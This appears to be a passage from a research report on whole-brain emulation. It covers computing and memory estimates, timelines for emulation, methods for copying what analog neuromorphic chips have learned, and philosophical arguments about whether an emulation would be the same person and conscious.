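Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is at least partly possible. As Schons describes their work, they combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size predicts its strength. This supports the approach of Bartol and colleagues, who used size to estimate how many bits a synapse stores.

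Schons cautions that nobody knows how well such predictions carry over to other individuals, brain regions or species. A synapse's size also indicates only its strength at the moment of fixation, not how quickly it weakens with use and recovers, or how its strength would have changed the next day. Holler's result therefore helps much more with a frozen-weight model than with one that learns.

Schons wants to go further and train an AI system to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, much as speech recognition systems are trained to turn sound into text. In each animal, researchers would record two blocks of about a cubic millimetre for some ten hours and then map the same tissue. One block would come from a region also recorded in other animals, and the other from a new region. He guesses that 50 to 500 cubic-millimetre-hours of recording might be a reasonable target,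 which would take roughly 3 to 25 animals and cost around $100 million. He calls the idea speculative and unproven.

One early attempt to carry over knowledge from one animal to another didn't work. Zanichelli and colleagues report on a program trained on recordings of about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva to forecast the brain's activity from its earlier activity. Training the program on two other fish first didn't improve its forecasts. This is weak evidence against Schons's idea, because the program used no wiring data and the result is a single failure on a new benchmark.

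### How many chips

Running the model is a separate problem from finding the right numbers to put in it. The usual calculation takes 86 billion neurons of five compartments each and 170 trillion synapses that follow the Tsodyks-Markram model. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. A synapse needs about 8 arithmetic operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and a neuron needs about 3.45 million a second:

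Synapses: 170 × 10¹² × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Neurons: 86 × 10⁹ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

The synapses account for 98% of the total. An H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, can do about 67 × 10¹² operations of this type per second, so the emulation would need

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 209,000 chips

The chip is much faster on the dense matrix arithmetic of ordinary AI models, but according to the memo, a simulation of a brain's sparse, irregular connections can't use that speed.

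Nearly all of the 10,000 updates to each synapse are unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far it has recovered. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so at one spike a second each synapse needs 800 times fewer operations than before. The neurons still need continuous updates, so the total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which about 5,000 chips could handle.

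The event-driven method also moves less data, and moving data is a worse problem than arithmetic. At 16 bytes per synapse, reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 million terabytes each second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the reads alone would take about 9 million chips.

### Why memory sets the limit

An emulated synapse takes up memory even when it is idle. According to the memo, memory rather than speed determines how many chips an emulation needs. Its estimates of 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and 10,000 to 40,000 H100s don't match, because an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them.

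The memo's appendix explains the difference. Its lower chip counts assume that the modellers save space by deleting the weakest synapses.

| What the simulation stores | Memory (petabytes) | Chips at 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| All synapses with short-term change only | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| All synapses with the data for lasting change | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| The same, with less precise numbers | 3.5 | 44,000 |
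| The same, after deleting some weak synapses | 2 | 25,000 |
| The same, after deleting most synapses | 1 | 12,500 |

The memo rounds the last three results to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. Going from 3.5 petabytes to 2 means deleting about 43% of the synapses, and going to 1 means deleting about 71%. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work after such deletions. Such a simulation would also fall short of Zanichelli and colleagues' proposed minimum for an emulation, which requires a complete connectome.

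The saving from less precise numbers is also uncertain, because learning often consists of many tiny changes that coarse numbers can round away. According to the appendix, keeping the learning data at full precision brings the total to about 4.5 petabytes, enough to fill about 56,000 chips. For an emulation that keeps all its synapses and can learn, 44,000 to 68,000 H100s is therefore a better estimate than 10,000 to 40,000.

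At $2 per chip-hour, the memo's range comes to $20,000 to $80,000 per hour of running time, and the higher range comes to $88,000 to $136,000. By the memo's calculation, an emulation on 20,000 chips could run at most about five times as fast as a brain. Each chip would simulate 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds for each 100-microsecond step, and all the chips have to exchange spikes before the next step can begin.

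Schons estimates that a mouse would take about 20 chips and a human 20,000, using the simplest possible neurons. He estimates the memory needed at 1 to 2 terabytes for the mouse and 1 to 3 petabytes for the human. At 80 gigabytes per chip, those chips would hold 1.6 terabytes and 1.6 petabytes, so memory seems to determine his chip counts too.

### Brain-sized simulations so far

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mainly because the processors spent so long waiting for data from one another. The team based the wiring on a magnetic resonance scan of its leader, Jianfeng Feng, and had to guess how individual cells connect. It used point neurons with an average of about 600 synapses each. Schons's estimates of the real number are about three to ten times as high.

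The Fudan team converted the simulated spikes into the signal a brain scanner would detect, compared it with scans of Feng, and found a moderate correlation. Because such scans average over many neurons, even a close match would reveal little about single cells. The CerebroSim run described earlier had twice as many synapses, but it too had no real map of the connections between cells.

Rodent models have tended to be smaller and more detailed. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, about 2% of a rat's neurons, with 14.2 billion synapses. The modellers gave each neuron a realistic shape and ion channels, and gave each synapse a supply of transmitter that could run down. The model reproduced some responses to whisker movements and the effects of switching off certain neurons.

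However, Blue Brain's modellers had no wiring diagram. They placed synapses where the branches of two neurons came close together, then removed some until the density matched measurements. They also approximated the input from the rest of the brain. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result was realistic only "in the statistical sense". As with any brain model, matching the recordings doesn't prove that the mechanisms are right.

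In 2020, Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex. They inferred the connections from a range of experiments and tuned them until the neurons fired much as they do in living mice. This model also wasn't built from a complete map of one animal's wiring. According to Schons, no rodent brain model had controlled a simulated body by October 2025, so researchers couldn't test these models on behaviour as they can with fly models.

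### When emulation might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios to estimate when whole-brain emulation would arrive. In each scenario, it arrives once three requirements are met: affordable computing power, a way to scan the brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and take about ten more, that a project would spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, and that the neuroscience problem can be solved.

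In this model, emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the scenarios where it succeeds, before 2053 in a quarter of them, and after 2080 in a quarter. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4%. Sandberg says the inputs are largely his own guesses, so the precise dates don't mean much.

Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, and neuroscience in 35%. Neuroscience now looks more likely to come last. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for several hundred emulations even at 68,000 chips each. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limit than hardware. In Sandberg's scenarios where neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can be sudden, and there may be enough computers to run many emulations almost immediately.

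Schons gives the following estimates, each of which depends on success at the smaller scale before it.

| Brain | Date | Cost | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or fish larva | 3 to 8 years from 2025–26 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost and 10 to 20 more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

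He calls the mouse and human dates optimistic. With the full allowance for error, a human emulation might not arrive until the late 2090s. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a similar forecast for the smallest brains, with emulations possible within the decade for a little over $100 million.

Schons's cost estimates look low. His insect budget includes $25 million for recordings and $50 million for connectomes, but he gives no figure for neuromodulation or for the growth and pruning of connections because he is too uncertain to guess. He considers both essential to a faithful emulation, so the $100 million total excludes two of the hardest parts. His estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation also depends on prices continuing to fall. At current equipment costs, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

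The memo gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date for a human emulation, but it relies on Schons and so isn't an independent forecast. According to the memo, such dates generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals. He considers copying one person's memories and personality a further and more speculative step.

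## Copying what an analog chip has learned

Operators could copy an emulation running on ordinary computers, or the contents of a digital neuromorphic chip, like any other file. What an analog chip has learned is harder to copy because the same weights give slightly different results on every chip. Engineers have several methods for handling these differences, which preserve most of a network's accuracy in small experiments and simulations, but none produces an exact copy.

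### Multiplying with a grid of memristors

A memristor grid, also called a crossbar, multiplies each row's voltage by the conductances of the devices on that row and adds up the resulting currents in each column. Suppose a column has three devices with conductances of 10, 20 and 30 microsiemens (µS), and each row carries 0.1 volts. The column then gives

0.1 V × (10 + 20 + 30) µS = 6.0 microamperes (µA)

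These are realistic values. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports reading devices at 0.1 volts and training a network with conductances between 8.2 and 32.9 µS.

Now suppose an engineer programs the same three values into a second chip, but the devices end up at 10.5, 19 and 31.5 µS. Each is 5% off, and the column gives

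0.1 V × (10.5 + 19 + 31.5) µS = 6.1 µA

The errors partly cancel, so the total is off by less than 2%, but even an error that small can change the chip's answer. In a simple classifier, each column stands for one possible answer, and the column with the largest current wins. If a rival column gives 6.05 µA on both chips, it wins only on the first.

A network also needs negative weights, and a conductance can't be negative. Most designs therefore use two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other, which can magnify the errors. Devices at 30 and 20 µS represent a weight of 10. If they end up at 31.5 and 19, the weight becomes 12.5, so a 5% error in each device causes a 25% error in the weight.

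### Mismatch, noise and drift

Device mismatch means small manufacturing differences that make nominally identical circuits behave differently. Random mismatch partly averages out. If 64 equal currents each have an independent error of about 5%, their sum has a typical error of 5% ÷ √64, or about 0.6%.

Systematic errors don't shrink this way. If every device is 5% low, the sum is 5% low, however many devices you add. This may not matter in a simple classifier, since all the columns drop together and the same one still has the largest output. It matters more when the error affects only one column, perhaps because that column's amplifier is weak.

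Mismatch stays constant, so engineers can calibrate the chip by measuring the mismatch and adjusting the circuits to compensate. Noise changes from one reading to the next, so calibration can't remove it, but averaging many readings reduces it. Drift is a slow change in the stored values that gradually makes the calibration and any earlier record of the weights out of date.

Drolet, Dawant and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer*, measured several kinds of error in small titanium dioxide crossbars. For example, they tuned a device to 125 µS forty times. The results varied randomly by 0.57% and were on average 0.42% too low, a systematic error that arose because the tuning procedure always approached its target from below.

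They also found that programming one device can change its neighbours. Their grids have no transistors to isolate the devices, so part of the programming voltage reaches all of them. Because these disturbances accumulate, the device programmed first is affected most and the last is not affected at all. A few devices were stuck and did not respond even to 75 pulses at the maximum voltage. An engineer copying a network onto such a grid has to allow for programming order, stuck devices and random error.

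### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022. According to Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Hinton meant a system that learns by using unknown properties of its own hardware, such as irregular wiring, so what it learns "dies with the hardware". Hinton calls the knowledge in an ordinary computer immortal, because people can run the same program or weights on another machine.

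Kleiner defines this distinction formally, starting from a processor's instruction set, the list of basic operations it can carry out. A program specifies the order of these operations and how the results of some feed into others. Processors with the same instruction set can run the same program even if their circuits differ. Kleiner generalises from this and calls a computation immortal if it can be assembled from some class of reference computations in the way a program is assembled from basic operations. All other computations are mortal.

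Any system capable of an immortal computation must therefore also be capable of its reference computations. Kleiner uses this to argue that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one.

The definition is less useful for deciding whether someone can copy a chip. Taken literally, it allows any computation to be its own reference, which would make everything immortal. Kleiner adds in explanation that a whole class of hardware has to implement the reference computations, and the distinction between mortal and immortal computation depends mostly on this condition. The definition is also all or nothing, whereas a network moved to another chip may keep most, half or none of its accuracy.

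Kleiner's notes give two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. On the "epistemic" reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, so measuring the hardware well enough could make it copyable. On the "ontic" reading, it depends on physical properties that no standard digital computation has, so better measurements might not be enough to copy it.

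Today's analog chips seem to fit the epistemic reading. As Ulmann and colleagues explain, an analog machine that tolerates small disturbances can't compute anything a digital machine can't. This doesn't refute the ontic reading, which is about the kind of process as well as its results, but an engineer who wants a chip with the same behaviour needs only the results.

### Moving weights onto BrainScaleS-2

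Experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 chip show how much accuracy a network can lose on circuits it was not trained on. In *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Weis, Spilger and colleagues (2020) trained two networks in software to recognise handwritten digits and then loaded them onto the chip.

| Where the network ran | Accuracy of the larger network | Accuracy of the smaller network |
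|---|---|---|
| In software, with full precision | 98.29% | 97.43% |
| In software, with weights rounded to 6 bits plus a sign | 98.10% | 97.36% |
| On the chip, after calibration only | 92.13% | 92.46% |
| On the chip, after further training | 98.01% | 96.30% |

Rounding the weights made little difference, but moving them to analog circuits roughly quadrupled the larger network's mistakes, from 190 to 787 per 10,000 images, even though the researchers had calibrated the chip. Before calibration, the same input could affect one neuron up to four times as strongly as another. Calibration reduced the variation to about 7%.

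The further training recovered most of the loss. The chip processed the training images, and a conventional computer used the measured outputs to calculate how to change the weights. Even when Weis and colleagues undid the most important calibration, that of the signal strengths and of the leak in each neuron, one pass through the training images brought the smaller network to 96.07%. But this training fits the weights to one particular chip, so the next chip would need its own training.

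Those networks had learned in software, so a master copy existed. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, studied weights that the chip had learned by itself. They used a BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses, on which a network learned to keep a paddle under the ball in a simple version of the video game Pong. The network received a reward of 1 for aiming at exactly the right column, 0.3 less for each column it was off, and nothing if it missed by more than three. After each move, the chip changed every weight by

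Δw = β · (R − R̄) · A

Here β sets the speed of learning, R is the reward, and R̄ is the average recent reward for that position of the ball. The term A measures how closely the synapse's input spikes came before the neuron's own spikes. A synapse therefore became stronger when it had contributed to a better result than usual.

This rule contains no information about mismatch, but the weights adapted to the mismatch anyway. Some neurons needed a stronger input than others to fire. For moves that earned no reward, each learned weight ended up below the level needed to make its neuron fire, so neurons that fired easily got weaker weights.

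To test how much the weights depended on particular circuits, Wunderlich and colleagues switched learning off and randomly reassigned the 32 neurons, so that most sets of weights drove a different physical circuit. They did this 100 times. The average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.37. Random play earns about 0.1, so a little over 40% of the advantage over random play remained. Another 50,000 rounds of learning, which take 25 seconds on this chip, raised the reward to 0.67.

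This was a stand-in for moving the weights to another chip, since all the neurons were on the same one. The researchers also hadn't calibrated the neurons individually, and a calibrated system would probably have lost less.

They did use three separate chips for another test, but moved only hyperparameters between them. These are settings the researchers choose before learning begins, such as how fast each neuron's voltage leaks away. They tuned a set of hyperparameters on each chip and tried every set on every chip. The network learned to play in all nine combinations, with 200 runs for each. A new chip can therefore replace an old one and learn the same task, but we can't tell from this test whether it could use the weights the old chip had learned.

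### Training a network to work on any chip

Retraining every new chip is slow, so some researchers try to make the weights tolerant of mismatch from the start. Wu and colleagues trained a network on a memristor chip while a conventional computer kept a precise record of every weight. The computer added up the small changes to each weight and reprogrammed the corresponding device only when their total was large enough. The network reached 97.73% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.7% in software. The computer's record provides a digital master copy throughout training, although the chip's actual conductances differ from it slightly.

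They then simulated programming the trained weights into new chips, with random errors typically half as large as the gap between neighbouring conductance levels. For each of three types of network, they trained ten versions and tried ten sets of errors on each. Two types lost almost no accuracy, and the third lost less than 2%. Networks trained in the usual way, without regard for the hardware, lost much more.

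This is encouraging, but it did not involve a second physical chip. The simulated programming errors were random, and random errors partly average out. A real chip might also have stuck devices or a shared offset.

Drolet and colleagues included some of these harder errors in training. At each step, their software altered the weights as a faulty crossbar might, based on their measurements of random variation, systematic shortfall and disturbance from neighbours. It also replaced some weights with the values of stuck devices. Training therefore had to find weights that would work despite these errors.

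The task was to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. Across thousands of simulated transfers, the network classified 79.5% of the test points correctly at least 95% of the time, compared with only 18.5% for an ordinary network. The improvement is large, but the task is tiny and these transfers were simulations too.

Both methods work only if developers use them during training, so they don't help someone copy a chip that has already adapted to its own peculiarities.

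### A copy that aged faster than the original

More recent work shows that memristors can keep what they have learned for months. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained hafnium oxide devices with pulses of less than one volt, which only lower a device's conductance. Each weight is the difference between two devices' conductances, so the researchers could still raise a weight by lowering the conductance of the device whose current is subtracted.

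Researchers set 3,456 devices to conductances between 16 and 100 µS and left them alone. After 90 days, 90.7% had drifted by less than 3 µS. A drift of 3 µS would be a 3% change for a device set to 100 µS, but about 19% for one set to 16 µS.

They also trained networks to tell apart four species, including polar bears and giant pandas, using features that an ordinary image network had extracted. A network trained with backpropagation, the standard method, lost about three percentage points of accuracy in a month. Another, trained with a simpler rule that sends signals only forwards, started at 88% accuracy and lost none in two months. Renaudineau and colleagues think its larger final layer helped by spreading the computation over more devices. These long tests followed only one network of each kind.

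One of their experiments comes close to making a copy. They took the final weights of a trained network, rounded them to six levels and wrote them into memristors by the usual method of repeatedly applying a pulse and checking the conductance. The software version was 90.62% accurate before rounding and 89.71% after. The rewritten memristors reached 90.07%, so at first the copy was about as accurate as its source.

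The researchers then read every device about 45,000 times over 25 hours. The network they had trained directly on the memristors stayed within about half a percentage point of its starting accuracy, while the rewritten one lost nearly three points. The experiment was designed to compare two ways of writing weights, not to test moving a network between chips, but it shows that two sets of memristors can start with similar weights and age differently.

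The likely reason is that the two methods act differently on the thin filament through which this type of memristor conducts. The usual writing method grows the filament with a strong current, which may leave it unstable, while the gentle pulses only wear down an existing one. Reading the conductance doesn't reveal whether the filament was grown or worn down.

A device's past use also affects how its conductance changes during learning. After many cycles, the same series of pulses lowers the conductance by more than it did at first, and some devices respond irregularly from the beginning. A copy with the same weights might therefore give the same answers as the original but change differently when it learns something new.

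BrainScaleS-2 has another kind of hidden state. Each synapse stores a record of recent spike timing as voltages on two small capacitors, and the learning rule depends on this record. A snapshot taken during learning would have to include those voltages as well as the weights.

### Four ways to make a copy

Someone who wants to copy an analog chip can choose from four methods, or combine them.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
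|---|---|---|
| Read the weights and program them into another chip | Access to every weight on both chips | The new circuits respond differently to the same weights |
| Train the network to tolerate variation | Control over the original training | It can't help with a chip that has already learned |
| Distil the network from its outputs | Only the ability to ask questions and record answers | It can miss behaviour that no question brings out |
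| Probe the device and fit a model to it | Control over the inputs and precise measurements, preferably at every layer | Errors build up, and hidden state may escape the measurements |

**Reading and reprogramming** is the most direct method. On BrainScaleS-2 the weights are digital settings, so an engineer can read them without error and write all 131,072 into another chip in about 5 milliseconds. The copy would still need calibration and probably some retraining.

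Conductances are harder to read. In the larger memristor array that Wu and colleagues simulated, neighbouring weight levels differ by 0.4 µA, but the converter that measures the current has a typical noise of 0.55 µA. The converter has to cover currents of up to 70 µA because it normally measures whole columns. A single reading would often give a neighbouring level instead of the correct one. Averaging 30 readings would reduce the noise to about 0.1 µA if the errors were independent, which would be enough to tell most levels apart.

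**Distillation** means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture and gives 70% to brown bear, 25% to sloth bear and 5% to polar bear. A student that gives 60%, 30% and 10% has an error of

(0.70 − 0.60)² + (0.25 − 0.30)² + (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.015

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this error over many pictures. The percentages contain more information than the answer "brown bear" alone, because they also show which mistakes the teacher comes close to making.

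The student can run on any hardware, so mismatch in the teacher's chip is no obstacle. But the student is only a functional copy. It may compute the same answers in a different way, and it may behave differently on inputs missing from the training set. If the teacher reacts oddly to one rare kind of picture, the student will probably not learn to do the same unless the training set includes such pictures. None of the chip experiments described above tested distillation from one analog chip to another.

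With **probing and fitting**, an engineer tries to recover the chip's internal values from its responses. This is simple for a single crossbar. If the engineer applies 0.1 volts to only the first row of the second chip in the earlier example, the column gives 1.05 µA, so the first conductance is 10.5 µS. Applying the same voltage to each of the other two rows in turn gives 1.9 and 3.15 µA, so their conductances are 19 and 31.5 µS. Each step measures a whole row, so 64 steps are enough for a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 devices.

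This gives the real conductances, including the errors, rather than the intended values. It is harder with several layers, because the engineer sees only their combined effect. One solution is to change an input slightly, measure how much the output changes and work through the network layer by layer, preferably with extra connections for reading the signals between layers.

Renaudineau and colleagues provide some evidence that models based on measured conductances can work. In their two-layer experiments, they read the conductances from the physical memristors and did the multiplication in software. They checked this shortcut on a single-layer network, where it gave about the same learning curve and final accuracy as multiplication on a chip. These results agree on average, but they don't show that the two methods gave the same answer for every picture.

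A fitted model may also have to include the chip's noise. When Wunderlich and colleagues simulated their Pong player with identical, noise-free neurons, it never did better than chance, because nothing made it try different moves. It learned once they added random currents. On the real chip, the circuits' own noise produced this variation, so a model that left it out could not have learned.

The best way to copy a chip that has already learned is probably to read its weights, program them into a calibrated chip and then briefly retrain the new chip. If the original training task is still available, the new chip can be retrained on it. If the original chip learned from events that nobody recorded, the new chip can only be trained to match the original's outputs, which is a form of distillation.

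### Costly or impossible?

Some people doubt that mortal computation would be a serious obstacle even for advanced AI. In the comments on Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), a LessWrong post about how fast AI could improve itself, one participant said that the densest and most efficient hardware would need analog synapses, which would make the knowledge hard to extract. Another replied that copying an analog chip is certainly harder than copying a file, but that a few hundred graduate students and engineers could probably solve the problem in a few years.

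This commenter suggested several of the methods described above. Designers could add connections for reading the signals between some of the layers, adding little to the chip's size or energy use. Developers could also distil a valuable network into a conventional computer and then copy it to as many analog chips as they liked, so that only the first copy would be expensive.

The person who had raised the problem largely agreed, but still expected copying to become more expensive as analog designs advanced. A third participant questioned whether developers would build such hardware. Training often works best when many identical copies of a system gather experience in parallel, which requires exact values that are easy to copy. This participant thought that leaving out the circuits that read each synapse would be a poor trade.

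The experiments so far mostly support the view that copying is laborious but possible. Weis and colleagues recovered nearly all of a network's accuracy on imperfect circuits, and relearning Pong took less than half a minute. But these were small networks doing simple tasks on chips that researchers built to be easy to measure. The estimate of a few hundred engineers is a guess, and nobody in the exchange offered a calculation for a large system.

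The need to save energy could also lead designers to make chips that are harder to read. In the memristor chip made by Wu and colleagues, the crossbars use less than 2% of the energy, and the surrounding circuits, including the converters, use most of the rest. A design that passed analog signals straight from layer to layer could save a lot of power, but its operators would no longer see those signals. Designers could keep some converters and switch them on only for copying, which would take up space but use little energy. Whether a future analog chip is easy to copy will therefore depend partly on whether its designers choose to include these converters.

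### Living tissue

Nobody can directly read the weights of living tissue and write them into another piece. Detailed scans kill the cells, and no instrument can set each synapse in a second brain to a chosen strength. Training for tolerance does not help either, because a brain has already adapted to its own cells by the time anyone wants to copy it.

Probing works only on a small scale. In a crossbar, an engineer can activate the rows one at a time while the weights stay fixed. Activating each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain in turn, for one second each, would take about 2,700 years. Some synapses change within minutes, and the probing itself could change them. Researchers can switch off learning on BrainScaleS-2 before they test it, but they have no equivalent switch for a whole brain.

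A weak form of distillation is still possible, since people can always record what a brain does and train a model to imitate it. Such a model has the same problem as the one trained on a diary. Researchers could also train a second neural culture on the same task as the first, but it would grow its own connections and be at best a functional copy.

To copy one brain's synapses in detail, researchers would have to preserve the brain, scan it and build a digital emulation from the scan. They would have to do this only once, because anyone could then copy the emulation as a file.

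## Whether a copy would be the same mind, and conscious

Suppose technicians scan a woman named Ana and start an emulation that has her memories. We can ask whether the emulation is Ana and whether it experiences anything. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) separates these questions by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Two beings can therefore be exactly alike without being the same person. Unlike the twin, though, an emulation gets its memories from the original, and many philosophers think this matters to whether it is the same person.

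### Who the copy would be

On the biological view, Ana continues only as long as her brain or body does, while on the psychological view she continues as long as someone's mental life carries on from hers. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that the psychological view requires the later mental states to resemble the earlier ones and be caused by them.

The psychological view has a problem when two later beings are both psychologically continuous with Ana. If she is identical to both, they must be identical to each other, yet they can sit in different rooms thinking different things. Philosophers have three main responses. Closest-continuer theorists say that Ana is whichever later being is most closely related to her. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which Ana can have with two people at once, rather than identity. Defenders of branching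 identity say that one person can continue as two.

The table applies these views to three cases. In the last one, scanning has destroyed Ana's brain and two emulations have run separately for a day.

| View | Scanning destroys the original | The original survives | Two copies live apart for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ana dies | Ana is the original, and the emulation is someone else | Neither copy is Ana |
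| Psychological | Ana survives as the emulation | Both have a claim, so the view needs an extra rule | Both have an equal claim |
| Closest continuer | Ana survives as the emulation | Ana is the original | The copies tie, so the rule picks neither |
| Parfit | What matters in survival continues | It continues in both | It continues in both, though they are two people |
| Branching | Ana continues as the emulation | Ana continues as both | Both continue Ana's life, and their lives have begun to differ |

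On the closest-continuer view, whether the emulation is Ana oddly depends on whether technicians in another room have destroyed her brain. In the last case, deleting one copy could turn the other into Ana, even though the remaining copy had not changed.

The case for branching draws on people who lose a whole hemisphere of the brain to disease or surgery and remain conscious, apparently as the same person. It also draws on patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut most of the connections between the hemispheres. Some tests suggest that these patients have two separate minds, but researchers disagree about whether they do. If either hemisphere could continue the patient alone, it would be strange if neither did so when both survived.

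*Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* defends branching with the distinction between types and tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. If a person is like the novel, two emulations can be the same person without being the same object. This works well at the moment of copying, but after a day the emulations have different memories. Suppose Ana made a promise before her brain was scanned, and one of her two emulations later signed a contract. Both remember the promise, but only one remembers signing the contract. A defender of this view has to say how much tokens can differ before they stop belonging to one type.

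Parfit's view handles the same cases more simply. It gives Ana as much reason to care about both futures as branching does, without requiring one person to be in two places. Branching also requires her stream of consciousness to divide, and it is hard to see what observation could confirm that.

### Two arguments about scanning

Chalmers gives one argument that destructive scanning kills the person and another that it doesn't. In the first, he imagines that a man named Dave is scanned and his brain survives. The emulation then seems to be a copy, and it is natural to think that the original Dave keeps his house and his friends. But if the emulation isn't Dave while his brain survives, destroying the brain shouldn't make it Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat the scan as a split, as Parfit would, so that Dave survives in both the brain and the emulation.

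In the second argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until none of the original is left after 100 months. Replacing 1% doesn't seem enough to end a person, so Dave apparently survives every step and therefore the whole process. The surgeons could also do this over hours, minutes or seconds, and it's hard to say why replacing everything at once should be different. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship can survive the gradual replacement of all its planks while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

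Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive scanning, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He considers gradual replacement safest, but none of the scanning methods described earlier works gradually on a living brain.

Other philosophers are also divided. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an identical body from new matter elsewhere. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. Among those who favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological view.

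More brain research probably won't settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree on every physical fact about a scan. But how technicians make a copy affects the strength of the case that it is Ana. An exact copy of an emulation keeps all the emulation's memories. A functional copy made by distillation may lack memories that its training questions didn't bring out, so the psychological case that it is Ana is weaker, even if it sounds just like her.

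### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that the emulation would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be it. The argument has these steps:

1. Engineers could replace each part of a brain with an artificial part that affects its neighbours in exactly the same way.
2. After each replacement, the person would behave as before and believe that nothing had changed.
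3. Consciousness would not vanish all at once.
4. Consciousness would not gradually fade.
5. So it would remain, and the fully artificial system would be conscious.

Much of the criticism concerns the first step. Seth collects reasons to doubt that silicon could do a neuron's job in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, passes through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from damaging by-products of its metabolism. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Chirimuuta likewise thinks that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be something more like a duplicate.

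These objections show that the replacement would be very hard to build, but not that a part that did the whole job would lack experience. An artificial neuron also only needs to match the original to within the brain's own noise, so the argument may still work without "exactly" in its first step.

The second step covers beliefs as well as behaviour. If the parts all interact as before, the person will still say "I see red". But someone could hold that believing you see red partly consists of experiencing red, so a person who had lost the experience would say the same words without having the same belief.

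Chalmers argues against sudden disappearance by imagining that surgeons divide up whichever part seems to make the difference. They could replace it in ten smaller pieces, then divide the crucial piece again. Eventually, either consciousness fades over several replacements or it depends on one tiny component, and he finds the second possibility extremely unlikely. A critic can answer that small causes sometimes have large effects, since a slight change in input can determine whether a neuron near its threshold fires. But the rest of the brain can respond to that neuron's spike, whereas in Chalmers's case consciousness would vanish while every other process carried on unchanged.

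If consciousness faded, people would be badly wrong about their own minds. Someone might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Ned Block, a philosopher whose objections Seth discusses, replies that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on the material, the replacement would change it even if the person didn't notice. People do overlook surprisingly large changes in what they see, but that is a much smaller error than being wrong about an experience while attending to it. Block's reply therefore shows that fading is possible but doesn't make it very plausible.

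Chalmers adds that people would come to accept partly artificial friends and relatives as conscious. He is probably right, but people would do so even if those friends and relatives were not conscious.

### Integrated information theory

Some researchers accept that an emulation could behave exactly like a person and still deny that it would have experiences like ours. This follows from integrated information theory, or IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch start from five features they consider self-evident in any experience:

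- It exists for the one who has it.
- It has a structure, with many parts.
- It is specific, and differs from other possible experiences.
- It is unified.
- It has definite limits in content and in time.

They then ask what a physical system must be like to have these features. Unity, for example, requires the parts to affect one another so that the whole does something the separate parts can't. Suppose two systems each have two cells, A and B, which can be 0 or 1. In the first system, each cell copies the other's last value. In the second, each cell copies its own. If you know the current state of either system, you can predict its next state with certainty.

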